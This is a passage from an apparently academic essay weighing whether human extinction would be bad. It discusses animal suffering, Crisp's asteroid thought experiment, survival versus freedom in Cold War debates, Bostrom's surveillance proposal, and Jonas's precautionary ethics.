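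Mogensen points out that Smart's argument has a gap, because humans aren't the only beings that suffer. Negative utilitarianism favours the end of all beings that can suffer, but it needn't favour the end of humanity alone, and might even oppose it. Land vertebrate populations fell by an average of 28% over about forty years, and human activity is a major cause. Many wild animals produce huge numbers of offspring, nearly all of which die young. If most of their lives are bad, the planet could contain more suffering without people than it does now.

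So even a negative utilitarian can't tell whether human extinction would be good without knowing a lot about animals. She would value survival only as a means, and only as long as people prevented more suffering than they caused.

### The case from animals

In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, Todd May (2018) thinks people cause far more animal suffering than they prevent. He describes three ways we cause it: climate change is devastating ecosystems, our growing population is taking over habitats, and factory farms breed vast numbers of animals for lives of misery. Animals also kill one another, but he thinks no other species does anywhere near as much harm.

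May thinks human extinction might be a good thing, but that it would also be a tragedy, because the world would lose art, science and a kind of wonder that few if any other animals can feel. He compares it to the fall of King Lear, who does wrong but still has our sympathy.

May weighs what we create against the suffering we cause by asking how many people it would be right to sacrifice to save the works of Shakespeare. He thinks even one innocent person would be too many. He also imagines a bomb in the Louvre, where rescuers can save either several people or the art, and expects that hardly anyone would choose the art. If our achievements aren't worth a few human lives, he argues, they can't be worth the suffering of so many animals, unless animals matter far less than we do.

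The Shakespeare example doesn't prove much, because many people refuse to kill an innocent person even for a much greater good. The Louvre example is better, since the rescuers aren't killing anyone. But both examples leave out most of what would be lost if humanity ended. Future people would have friendships, children and ordinary pleasures as well as Shakespeare. Anyone who thinks happy lives make the world better will want to count these too, but May weighs animal suffering only against our achievements.

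Writers also disagree somewhat about how bad the animals' lives are. Most land vertebrates that people kill for food are chickens, and American farms alone produced nearly nine billion for meat in 2007. Mogensen quotes one writer who calls their conditions "Dante-esque", with birds lying in dirty litter and developing blisters and sores. But he cites two researchers who think the chickens' lives may be worth living, partly because the birds have plenty of food and only about 5% die before slaughter.

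If these animals' lives are only slightly bad, Mogensen suggests that one could resist May's conclusion by holding that the best human lives contain goods, such as deep understanding or artistic creation, that no number of slight harms can outweigh. But this view has the same structure as absolute priority, and it would justify creating any number of slightly miserable animals for the sake of one excellent human life. It also doesn't help to resist May's conclusion if the animals suffer intensely.

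Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) asks why we shouldn't stop destroying the world instead. May's answer is that nothing suggests we will. That could be true, but the extinction he has in mind would need far more cooperation than reform would. If people could all agree to have no children, they could presumably agree to close factory farms, which would remove much of the suffering while keeping the art. May's argument is therefore more convincing as a judgement about what will happen if people don't change than as advice about what they should do.

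How humans went extinct would matter too. Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, which discusses May's later book on the subject, notes that a nuclear war would harm too many other animals. Humans would have to disappear without wrecking the planet, perhaps because they could no longer have children.

If May is right, whether humanity should survive depends partly on how it behaves. The survival premise would then hold only on the condition that people stop causing suffering on this scale. Until they did, reducing that suffering might be more urgent than making survival more secure.

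### Should you deflect the asteroid?

In *Would extinction be so bad?*, the moral philosopher Crisp (2021) considers the extinction of all sentient life. He imagines that a huge asteroid is about to hit the Earth and end any possibility of life here, and that you can deflect it. Crisp thinks it isn't obvious that you should, though most people would do so without hesitation.

He starts with the suffering that deflecting the asteroid would allow. He cites an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that there could be a quadrillion (10¹⁵) future people, along with many more animals. Bostrom uses such numbers to argue for survival, but they increase the importance of future suffering as well as future happiness. If the average future life were bad, Bostrom's calculation would make extinction enormously valuable.

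To compare the two, Crisp uses a test from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which God offers you the chance to live through every experience, good and terrible, that will ever occur if life continues. Crisp says he wouldn't accept.

Refusing the offer might not show that the future is bad on balance, though. People may refuse because they fear the worst parts or can't imagine how good the best parts would be. Also, one person would have to endure every agony in turn, whereas in reality each sufferer endures only her own.

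Crisp's other argument depends on the idea that no amount of good can make up for some pains. Some people would choose an endless, barely noticeable headache over a year of the worst possible agony, which suggests that no number of mild pains can be as bad as an extreme one. Crisp asks us to imagine a choice between immediate extinction and an hour of torture by electric shock followed by a period of pleasure and other goods. He thinks it "not unreasonable" to say that no amount of good could counterbalance the hour of torture. If so, the best outcome would be for the asteroid to hit.

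He adds that most of us are poor judges of such pain. Jacobo Timerman, who was tortured in Argentina, found the pain impossible to convey. The writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered for years from a tumour, said that during a remission she could no longer remember her pains.

This is a good reason for humility, but the conclusion still seems too strong. If nothing can outweigh an hour of torture, a single such hour would condemn a future in which trillions of people live happily for millions of years. The view also has the same problem with small risks as giving survival absolute priority. People who drive to see their friends accept a tiny chance of burning to death in a crash. If no amount of friendship could outweigh that agony, and small chances of it count in proportion to their size, they should stay at home. Someone can avoid this by giving very bad pain great but finite weight, but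 she then has to estimate how much of it the future will contain.

The Mises Institute's *Anti-life Ethics*, a reply to Crisp, argues that he judges human life from the outside, as if he were God regretting the creation, and that human beings shouldn't do this at all. May considers a related objection, that the loss of art and science would be a loss only from a human viewpoint, which would no longer exist. He accepts that the viewpoint is human, but replies that the question is also a human one, asked by people who exist now.

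May's answer seems right. Someone can decide from a human point of view that a suffering patient would be better off dead, and she can think the same about many people at once without imagining she is God. If the Mises Institute's objection succeeded, it would also count against Bostrom, who adds up lives across a supercluster. Survival would then matter because of what living people value, as it does for Lenman and Scheffler.

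A more modest reply is that the future may be much better than the past. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit asked whether all of human history would turn out to have been worth it. He leaned towards yes, writing that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". As Mogensen says, "might" is much weaker than "will", and a pessimist can agree that our descendants could make the future very good and still expect them to fail.

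But Parfit's hope may be enough to justify deflecting the asteroid. If people survive and later find strong evidence that Crisp's fears were correct, they can still decide to have no more children, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. This answer is incomplete because people will suffer in the meantime, and later generations might keep having children whatever the evidence showed. But it gives someone who is unsure a reason to wait for more evidence.

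Crisp says he is "not claiming that extinction would be good", only that it might be and that we should think about it much more. If he is right, survival could still be very important, but anyone who claims it has absolute priority needs to explain how they know the future will be good.

### From judging to acting

None of this permits killing anyone. Crooked Timber's *Better Never to Have Been* (2008) explains that Benatar thinks we have a strong moral reason to bring about extinction, but only by permissible means, such as not having children and choosing abortion, and not by murder or forced abortion. May says he has no final answer on whether living people should end their lives to spare animals, but he stresses that they have much to lose by dying, whereas people who are never born lose nothing.

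Crisp comes closest to drawing a practical conclusion. He suggests that if the stakes are as he describes, you might have a duty to let the asteroid hit, even though that would be bad for you and those close to you. But someone who could easily save eight billion people and chose not to would have to justify that choice to each of them, even if letting someone die is less serious than killing her, as many people think.

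A negative utilitarian can't always judge extinction good without also permitting someone to cause it. If she also believes that the right act is always the one that leads to the least suffering, she should use Smart's weapon whenever it would have that result. In practice, an attempt to end humanity would probably cause terrible suffering and leave survivors, but that is a reason to doubt the plan would work. Most people think killing everyone would be wrong even if the plan worked.

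Simon Knutsson (2022) asks what someone may do if she thinks extinction would be less bad than continued existence, or that other things are more important than preventing it. He defends ordinary activities such as publishing an article, advising a government, or arguing that money for space settlement should go towards preventing violence. He sets aside killing and forced sterilisation, and distances himself from a website that calls on activists to sabotage programmes for deflecting asteroids.

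He thinks a person with these views may also take part in decisions about dangerous technology. A new biotechnology might greatly reduce illness but carry some risk of extinction. People who disagree about how bad extinction would be can disagree about whether to develop it, even if none of them wants humanity to end.

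## May freedom and justice be sacrificed for survival?

Most philosophers who think extinction might be good still reject killing or coercing anyone to bring it about. People who want humanity to survive also have to decide which means are acceptable. A government might lower the risk of extinction by watching everyone, suspending elections or giving in to a tyrant who threatens nuclear war. If survival has absolute priority, the government should do any of these things for even a tiny reduction in risk.

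### From "necessary" to "more valuable"

The most common argument for giving survival absolute priority is that nobody can be free, just or happy unless humanity survives, so survival must matter more than freedom, justice and happiness combined. People rarely state the other premise this argument needs, which is that if one thing can't exist without another, the second is worth more than any amount of the first.

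The premise that human survival comes before every other good has absurd results. If survival comes first because all other goods depend on it, then the survival of plants would matter more than any amount of human life, since people can't live without plants. The premise also fails for small risks, since a driver can reasonably accept a slight risk of death to see her friends.

A weaker argument for putting survival first succeeds. Extinction destroys freedom along with everything else, while a tyranny leaves people alive, so certain extinction is worse than certain tyranny if life under the tyranny is worth anything at all. But real choices involve risk. Let a free future be worth 1, extinction 0, and a future under tyranny *t*. If staying free carries a chance *p* of extinction and submitting carries none, staying free has an expected value of 1 − *p*, which is greater than *t* whenever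 *p* is less than 1 − *t*.

Someone who thinks tyranny would halve the value of the future should therefore accept any risk of extinction below 50% to avoid it. If she also thinks extinction is an evil beyond the loss of that value, her limit falls to (1 − *t*)/(1 + *w*), where *t* is the fraction of the future's value that would remain under tyranny and *w* is the size of the extra evil relative to the future's full value. When *w* is 4, her limit is 10%. Giving survival absolute priority would reduce the limit to zero, but the argument from necessity does not support that.

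Etzioni makes a similar claim about individual rights in *A Right Above All Others*. He argues that protecting life should take precedence in American foreign policy, and points out that the Declaration of Independence puts life before liberty. But his right to life includes freedom from maiming and torture, so a regime could violate it every day while keeping the species going for centuries.

The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) described a bolder version in *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium in the magazine *Partisan Review*. Some people had told him that all ideals are meaningless unless someone will survive, so it is senseless to die for one. Hook thought it would take a book to answer the fallacies in this, but a single example may be enough. A guard who refuses to torture a prisoner an hour before an asteroid destroys the Earth does the right thing, even though nobody will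 be left to remember it.

### Lost freedom can return

A better reason to put survival first is that extinction is irreversible. If people give up their freedom to survive, they or their descendants may get it back, as people have overthrown many tyrants.

On the total view, the chance that a tyranny becomes permanent can greatly change how much extinction risk people should accept to avoid it. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years, and a tyranny would make life worthless for 100 of them. Submitting would mean losing one ten-thousandth of the future, so people should submit to avoid any risk of extinction greater than 1 in 10,000. If there is a 10% chance that the tyranny never ends, the expected loss rises to about a tenth of the future, and people should accept a risk of extinction of up to about 10% to stay free.

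It is hard to judge whether a tyranny could last forever. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers, whom the Nazis banned from teaching, considered the question soon after foreign armies had freed his country. In a passage quoted in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, he warned that if dictatorship conquered the English-speaking world from within, "there would no longer be an outside, nor a liberation". He didn't believe people could be enslaved forever, but thought this would be a very distant comfort.

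Hook gave more practical reasons for doubting that people could overthrow a communist world government. Those who resisted Hitler had help from countries that were still free or hostile to him. A communist dictatorship would also organise its own fake underground to trap its opponents. If it alone had nuclear weapons, it could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered opponents.

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, less than thirty years after Hook wrote this. But it always had richer and freer rivals, so its fall is weak evidence about a tyranny that ruled the whole world. Such a regime might also use advanced AI to enforce its rules, a possibility that MacAskill and Assadi take seriously.

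Anyone who fears extinction because it is irreversible should fear permanent tyranny for the same reason. Even a temporary tyranny causes irreversible losses. It kills people, and if it lasts a century, many others live under it for the rest of their lives.

People who ask for a temporary sacrifice of freedom may also fail to restore it. One contributor to *The Cold War and the West* mocked the idea that the West could close some wings of its "museum of values" and reopen them once it had survived. The contributor noted that the Russians were also promising freedom once they had defeated capitalism.

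### Callahan's two tyrannies

In *The Tyranny of Survival* (1973), the American bioethicist Daniel Callahan warned that people could use survival to override any other value precisely because everything else depends on it. If someone objects that an emergency measure violates her rights, the government can answer that her rights will be worthless if everyone is dead, and it can give that answer to every objection, however cruel the measure. Callahan's examples include the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, apartheid in South Africa, and Nazi claims about the survival of the "Aryan race".

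In these cases governments appealed to the survival of a nation or race, and they exaggerated or invented the danger. These abuses are a good reason to demand evidence from anyone who appeals to survival. But Callahan's objection also covers real dangers. He thought that if humanity could survive only by degrading itself, there would be no moral reason to try.

Callahan regarded survival as a basic human need and didn't want people to ignore it. He also thought individualism could become a tyranny of its own if people pursued their private desires without regard for the community. Kirkus Reviews (1973) describes his essays as setting selfish individualism against public morality, and the collective urge for survival against individual rights. Callahan wanted a shared morality that restrains both individuals and the use of technology but still protects the rights that make survival worthwhile.

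This balance gives survival heavy weight, but enough degradation can outweigh it. Agreeing with Callahan that both survival and rights matter does not settle hard cases. He asked, for example, which kidney patients should get costly dialysis, and whether society may forbid people to have children with serious disabilities.

### Better red than dead?

In the Cold War, many people thought they might have to choose between survival and freedom. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell helped lead the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. *The Quick and the Dead* (1958), an editorial in the ethics journal *Worldview*, summarised the campaign's position that nuclear annihilation was certain if the situation continued much longer, and that the West should therefore be willing to risk temporary domination by the Soviet Union.

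Russell didn't put peace above everything else, though. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter*, a profile from the early 1960s, notes that he had supported the war against Hitler. He later thought it would have been worth threatening the Soviet Union with war to bring atomic weapons under international control. The profile adds that his *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) never advocates surrender.

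In that book, Russell admitted that he couldn't easily refute people who thought no world was better than a communist one. But he objected to them imposing this opinion on everyone else by "the infliction of the death penalty upon all of them". A person may choose to die for her own freedom, but a nuclear war would also kill children, people in neutral countries, and everyone who would rather live under a bad government than die.

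Russell's point still has force despite the objection that surrender also imposes something terrible on people who would rather fight, because those people would at least be alive to resist or escape. But his point is about consent and would also count against a war that killed only half of humanity, so it doesn't show that the survival of the species outranks everything else.

Russell's reason for wanting humanity to survive allows exceptions. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) imagines the last man pleading for humanity before Osiris, the Egyptian judge of the dead. The man can't claim that people have generally been happy, because Russell thinks most have lived in hardship since the invention of agriculture. He appeals instead to what people have learned about the universe, to art and love, and to the wiser world they might still create. Russell concludes that these possibilities make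 the species worth preserving. If a tyranny ended them permanently, he would have much less reason to prefer life under that tyranny to extinction.

The journalist Irving Kristol asked the campaigners whether having no world at all could ever be better than having some worlds. The editorial in *Worldview* answered that it never could, and predicted that in five hundred or a thousand years it wouldn't seem very important whether the Americans or the Russians had won. The prediction assumes that the loser's way of life could eventually return. "Never" is also too strong, since nearly everyone would prefer an empty world to one in which every life was unrelieved torment.

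Hook rejected the choice between war and surrender. He thought the balance of terror could hold until both sides agreed to disarm under proper controls, and he was convinced there would be no nuclear war as long as the West was prepared to use nuclear weapons to defend itself. He also doubted that surrender would bring safety, because the Soviet and Chinese communists might fight each other and leave the West "both Red and Dead". Soviet and Chinese troops did fight on their border seven years later.

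Some people said that surrender would be less terrible now that Stalin was dead. Hook asked whether they would have resisted if he were still alive. If annihilation is the greatest of all evils, they could not consistently have resisted even then, and it makes no difference how mild his successors are. Anyone who thinks it makes a difference is weighing survival against freedom, and so doesn't give survival absolute priority.

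He was less convincing when he argued that people who want survival on any terms can't explain why anyone should have died fighting Hitler. Those soldiers risked their own lives, not the existence of humanity. Someone who gives humanity's survival absolute priority can admire them and still refuse to risk a nuclear war.

Hook also thought that a promise to disarm whatever the Soviet Union did would encourage it to refuse any reasonable agreement. More generally, if a government is known to give in to every threat of extinction, anyone who can credibly threaten to end the world can make it do anything. This is an objection to giving in to every threat, but not to absolute priority itself. If the government can foresee that giving in would lead to more threats and a higher total risk, absolute priority requires it to refuse.

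Much of the dispute between Russell and Hook was about *p*, the chance that staying free would end in annihilation. Russell thought it was high and Hook thought it was low, so they could have agreed about the value of freedom and still given opposite advice. Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* rejected both "better red than dead" and "better dead than red", and saw no point in choosing in advance while the choice could still be avoided.

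### Is bare life worth any price?

Jaspers went further than Hook. According to *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024), Jaspers treated nuclear annihilation and totalitarian rule as equally grave dangers in *The Future of Mankind* (1958). He thought freedom made a life truly human, and that humanity must not get rid of the bomb "at the cost of eliminating a truly human life". He held that all life, not only individual life, could be staked for a life worth living. In the sum above, this makes *t* zero, so people should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty rather than submit to totalitarian rule.

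That seems much too harsh. People living under Hitler and Stalin fell in love, raised children and made jokes about the government, and most of them wanted to go on living. Killing them all to spare them from tyranny would not have helped them. Jaspers could reply that permanent tyranny everywhere is different from a few decades of tyranny with free countries elsewhere. But he would still have to explain why he may risk the lives of people who disagree with him, which was Russell's objection.

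Jaspers admired sacrifice, but a nuclear war might leave nobody for whom the sacrifice was made. Hans Morgenthau, a political scientist who praised Jaspers's book, pointed out that a soldier's death can have meaning because she chooses to risk it for a cause that outlives her. A nuclear war would kill tens of millions of people who had not chosen to take that risk, and destroy the society that might have remembered them.

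Jaspers hoped to avoid both dangers. As Andren describes it, he proposed that countries accept treaties and shared institutions that limited their sovereignty. He thought this would require individuals to change morally first. The French writer Maurice Blanchot complained that people had been hearing such appeals in vain for two thousand years. Agamben (2023), in *Atomic Warfare and the End of Humanity*, considers this objection pertinent. Bouvier (2024), in *Peur de la bombe atomique ou peur des Enfers ?*, adds that Jaspers found the bomb acceptable in American hands and monstrous in communist ones. His fear of tyranny thus led him to accept some of the danger he wanted humanity to escape.

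### Kant's price for justice

A free government might be able to prevent extinction only by treating some of its citizens unjustly. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant wrote that if justice perishes, human life on earth no longer has any worth. He was discussing punishment, though the remark sounds like a judgement about whether humanity should survive. He imagined doctors proposing to spare a condemned criminal who agreed to undergo dangerous experiments that might benefit everyone. Kant thought justice stops being justice if anyone can buy it, so a court should refuse the proposal with contempt.

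Kant's point was about what people may do, like the rule against a surgeon killing one patient to save five. He didn't expect justice to put the world in danger. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he took the old saying "let justice be done, though the world perish" to mean that justice should prevail even if all the rogues in the world perished as a result.

The rule is hardest to defend when the victim would die anyway. Suppose the only way to stop a plague that will kill everyone is to kill an innocent woman who carries it. If the government refuses, she will die of the plague with everyone else. Many people who think the surgeon must not kill his patient would allow this killing. Killing her would be much harder to justify if the plague were 200 years away, because she would lose the rest of her life for the sake of people she will never meet. Someone who gives survival absolute priority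 has to treat the two cases the same way.

### Forced births

Humanity could also die out because too few people want children. If nothing else would prevent this, giving survival absolute priority would require a government to force women to give birth.

In *On the survival of mankind*, the philosopher Jan Narveson (1983) argues that we have no duty to continue the species. People who don't exist can't take part in a social contract or have rights that limit what we do now, and on a person-affecting view nobody has to create new people just to prolong the species. A utilitarian who wants to maximise total happiness might disagree. Narveson sees survival as a shared interest that people sustain by freely choosing to have children. He therefore rejects compulsory genetic selection and state control of reproduction, including forced childbearing.

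His conclusion that births may not be forced is easier to accept than his premise that we have no duty to continue the species. Frick and Scheffler think we do have reasons to continue it, so they could reject the premise and still oppose forced births. A rich man may have a duty to help the sick, and perhaps the state may tax him to pay for hospitals, but it may not take one of his kidneys. Forcing a woman through pregnancy and childbirth is at least as serious an invasion of her body. So even if humanity as a whole has a duty to continue, it doesn't follow that anyone may use a particular woman to fulfil it.

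If falling birth rates threatened human survival, governments would also have generations to try gentler measures, such as making housing and childcare cheaper. A government that used force before trying them couldn't honestly claim that survival required it.

Narveson's argument doesn't rule out coercion to stop mass murder. The police may break into a laboratory where someone is making a lethal virus, because the people in danger already exist and have rights.

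### Surveillance as the price of safety

If one person could kill everyone, the police might have to watch every home. Bostrom develops this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom thinks civilisation could hardly have survived in its present form if people had discovered a way to make them from household materials.

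His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventive policing and global governance. He defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, so the hypothesis could be true even if extinction were very unlikely.

Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he recognises that it could help a despotic government stay in power.

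Huemer (2020), a libertarian, reluctantly reaches a similar position in *The Case for Tyranny*. He expects technology to keep getting cheaper and more powerful, and thinks people can misuse almost any of it. Eventually, he argues, one person will be able to destroy everything, and among eight billion people, someone will want to. He doubts that governments can identify every dangerous technology in time to restrict it, or that defences will keep up with attacks. That leaves constant monitoring of everyone, including government officials, or "a better alternative", which he asks readers to suggest.

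The monitoring would have to be extraordinarily good. Suppose one person in a billion wants to destroy the world and has the means to do it, or about eight people in total. If the system has a 99% chance of stopping each of them, there is still about an 8% chance that at least one succeeds.

One of Huemer's readers objected that the state has historically been the best tool for destroying whole peoples, so a stronger state is itself a danger. Huemer agreed but answered that this doesn't solve the problem of dangerous individuals. The two dangers should be added together, as they are for the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example. Suppose surveillance would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1% but add a 5% chance of a permanent tyranny that makes the future worthless. The total risk of losing the future falls from 10% to about 6%, so surveillance is worthwhile. If it adds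 a 15% chance of such a tyranny, people are better off without it. Someone who gives absolute priority to the bare survival of the species has to accept surveillance in both cases.

### Thiel on restraint and world tyranny

The investor Peter Thiel thinks the greater danger comes from people who warn about extinction. In four private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he argued that limits on technology threaten to bring about global totalitarian rule (AFP, *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'*, 2025, citing the Washington Post's account of the recordings). He said this century's Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and gave Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples. He also saw tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as the beginnings of a world government.

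Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) quotes Thiel on how such a figure would take power: "You talk about existential risk nonstop." Frightened people would accept global control in return for a promise of peace and safety. Without the theology, this is close to Callahan's warning that people can use survival to override any other value.

Thiel has an obvious personal stake. Fortune (2026), discussing a later printed version of the argument, observes that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) finds the lectures surprisingly libertarian, and notes that Thiel co-founded the surveillance company Palantir. None of this shows that he is wrong, and some who call for restraint have given him reason to fear it. Hans Jonas considered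 whether a well-meaning tyranny might be better than a democracy at imposing the sacrifices that survival requires.

But restraint doesn't have to lead to a world state. Governments have allowed international inspectors into their nuclear facilities for decades and are still sovereign. The amount of control needed depends on the technology. If only a few enormous facilities can produce it, inspectors can watch those and leave everyone else alone. Thiel's fear is more plausible for the technologies that worry Huemer, which anyone could use at home.

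But leaving such technologies unrestricted might not protect freedom. After an attack that killed a billion people, frightened survivors might demand far more surveillance than anyone had proposed before it. New technology can also give governments better tools for watching and controlling people, so restricting it could sometimes make permanent tyranny less likely.

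## Must a technology that might end humanity be refused?

Most people who want to restrict a dangerous technology would still accept a small enough risk in return for a large enough benefit. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English edition 1984) that no benefit could justify risking the existence of humanity.

### How Jonas reaches the rule

Jonas thought older moral rules dealt mainly with neighbours and contemporaries, because people's actions rarely affected anyone else. Modern technology lets one generation ruin the conditions of life for every later one. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains that Jonas worried less about nuclear war, which ordinary fear might prevent, than about a gradual catastrophe caused by growing production, consumption and population.

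Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative. Bazin (2004), in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works*, quotes the version that requires people to act so that the effects of their actions "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". The word "genuine" is important because Jonas wanted to protect what makes people human as well as their existence. Keeping a few million people in comfortable reserves, as endangered animals are kept, would presumably break his rule.

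People can't follow this imperative without some view of what a technology will do, and experts often disagree. Jonas's answer was to give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", because the stakes are enormous and our power to change the world has outgrown our ability to predict the results. He also defended people whose warnings fail to come true because others heed them and prevent the disaster. "To have been wrong may be their merit," he wrote. That is fair, but he doesn't solve the problem that a successful warning and a false alarm can look exactly alike afterwards, so people may never learn which prophets to trust.

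Jonas called his method for thinking about such disasters the "heuristics of fear". A heuristic is an aid to discovery, and he thought people discover what they value by imagining its loss, since we know what we don't want much sooner than what we do want. A reader of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* may learn how much she values freedom by recoiling from a society without it. We don't automatically fear for people who will live in 300 years the way we fear a mugger, so Jonas thought we have a duty to imagine what might happen to them, and a further duty to let the thought affect us.

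A disaster only has to be possible for us to learn what we value by imagining it. But this method is less useful for guiding decisions. Huxley's readers, for example, can learn that freedom matters without learning which inventions threaten it.

The prohibition comes from Jonas's discussion of wagers. In his view, every action is partly a bet, usually with other people's interests at stake. A person may stake her own life, as Jonas thought Achilles had the right to do when he chose a short and glorious life over a long and dull one. Nobody can avoid staking some of other people's interests, but staking everything they have needs a special excuse. A statesman may risk his whole nation in a war to save it from destruction, but not merely to make it greater. Jonas thought most new technology was an attempt at improvement, which people can live without. He held that nobody may ever stake "the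 existence or the essence of man as a whole", because humanity has no right to commit suicide.

Achilles must not gamble with other people's lives because they could lose them. This reason covers everyone now alive, but it doesn't obviously cover people who would never be born, since on a person-affecting view they lose nothing. To extend the argument from Achilles to humanity, Jonas therefore also needs a reason why there should be people at all.

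### Why should there be people?

Jonas looks for that reason in biology, in an argument Chernilo (2017) explains in *Responsibility*. Every organism works to keep itself alive, so nature contains purposes before any human thinks about them. Jonas held that being able to have purposes is good in itself and "infinitely superior" to having none. Anyone who tries to deny this has adopted a purpose in doing so. Living things therefore ought to exist, and since only humans can take responsibility for the rest of life, humans ought to exist too.

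If purpose were infinitely better than its absence, no finite benefit could justify risking the end of all purpose. But a tapeworm also works to keep itself alive, and few people conclude from this that tapeworms ought to exist. Someone can also pursue a purpose, such as cooking dinner, without believing that the universe is better because people cook. And human extinction would leave billions of other purposeful creatures alive. So the argument depends heavily on the special value of beings who can be responsible, which brings it much closer to Frick's view that humanity has final value.

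Jonas seems to have known that he hadn't proved his starting point. In a note that Dinneen discusses, he admitted that his axiom was "somewhat of an argumentum ad hominem", because it exploits a preference his readers already have. Many readers do prefer existence to nothing, but that doesn't show that existence outweighs every other consideration, however small the chance of losing it.

### Tyranny and the noble lie

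Jonas doubted that rich democracies would make the sacrifices he thought necessary. He considered whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might do better, and thought a sober form of Marxism might inspire more frugality than capitalism. He also wondered whether leaders might have to use Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood told for the public good, to make people enthusiastic about consuming less. He wrote that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary".

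Interpreters disagree about how seriously to take this. Dinneen reports that Vittorio Hösle admired the passage as a "grandiose blend of Platonism and Machiavellianism", while Marianna Gensabella Furnari found the appeal to a noble lie self-contradictory, because responsibility has to come from freedom and nobody can impose it by deceit. Kerry Whiteside thinks Jonas's reasoning leads to authoritarian rule in the name of ecology.

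Dinneen defends him by reading the passages as more examples of the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas describes a future tyranny so that people will change their habits in time to avoid it. This fits his remark that "Perhaps the grim truth can also inspire", which he called the better hope. But Jonas also compared the strengths of real communist and capitalist states at some length, which would be odd if he only wanted to frighten his readers. Jonas's own rule gives a stronger reason to reject the tyranny. It forbids anyone to stake the essence of humanity, so it also forbids gambling on a government that might permanently destroy people's capacity for free and responsible choice.

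### From Jonas to the precautionary principle

According to Dinneen, scholars generally accept that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, although he never used the term in the book. The principle is a family of rules that call for restraint when an activity might cause grave harm, even if no one has proved that the harm is likely. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which countries may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

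This removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't require banning anything. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology, and the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that these versions aren't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) thinks the strong version of the principle gives no guidance. He calls it "literally paralyzing" because every step, including regulation and inaction, creates some risk. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to approve a new drug. The principle forbids approval because the drug might have a deadly side effect, but it also forbids delay because patients might die while they wait for more trials.

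Sunstein's objection is weaker against Jonas, because his absolute ban covers only gambles with humanity itself. Few regulators will face a drug whose approval and rejection could each end the species. But some choices about powerful technology do carry a risk of extinction either way. In Case B, building the technology carries a 1% risk of extinction and not building it carries a 2% risk. Bazin criticises Jonas for ignoring natural threats such as meteorites. If people might need a dangerous machine to stop an asteroid, refusing to build it doesn't keep humanity out of danger.

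### When precaution gives an answer

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle by restricting it. Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, starts from a rule called maximin, which tells people to compare the worst possible outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a rule for everyday life this is absurd, since it would stop anyone from crossing a road to buy bread. Gardiner thinks it is reasonable when four conditions hold, the first three of which he takes from John Rawls's theory of justice:

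1. The people deciding don't know how likely the outcomes are, or have good reason to distrust the figures they have.
2. They care little about anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Most choices don't meet these conditions, which answers much of Sunstein's objection. The patients waiting for a new drug care very much about what they could gain, so the principle doesn't apply to them.

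Case A doesn't meet the conditions as it stands either, since everyone knows that the risk is 1%. Suppose instead that nobody has any idea how likely the technology is to cause extinction. Refusing it guarantees people the future they would have had without it, while building it might destroy that future for a gain of 5%. If people can happily do without the extra 5%, they should refuse. The principle gives no answer in Case B with unknown odds, because the worst possible outcome is extinction whether or not people build the technology, so refusing it doesn't guarantee survival.

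The principle therefore counts against a dangerous technology only if four conditions hold: there is a credible way it could end humanity, nobody has reliable odds of that happening, people can live well enough without it, and going without it would not expose them to an equally terrible disaster. An experiment to make a virus more contagious out of mere curiosity might meet all four, but a machine for deflecting asteroids might not. According to *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, artificial intelligence may be a case of unknown probabilities, but the other three conditions would also have to hold.

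Gardiner's case for refusal depends heavily on his second condition. Someone who cares little about the possible gain and dreads the possible loss hardly needs a special principle in order to refuse. His version is still useful because it lets her refuse without inventing a probability. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that no single rule can capture what people mean by precaution, and that a handful of different practices from navigation capture it better.

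*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) favors basing precaution on risk-avoidance, the idea that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when we know the odds. This could justify refusing the technology in Case A. Someone who gives the 1% chance of extinction as much weight as an ordinary person gives a 5% chance would score the technology at 0.95 × 1.05, just below the score of 1 for not building it, so she would narrowly prefer to refuse. But she would build it if the gain were larger, so she gives survival heavy weight without ruling out the risk.

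### When every option carries some risk

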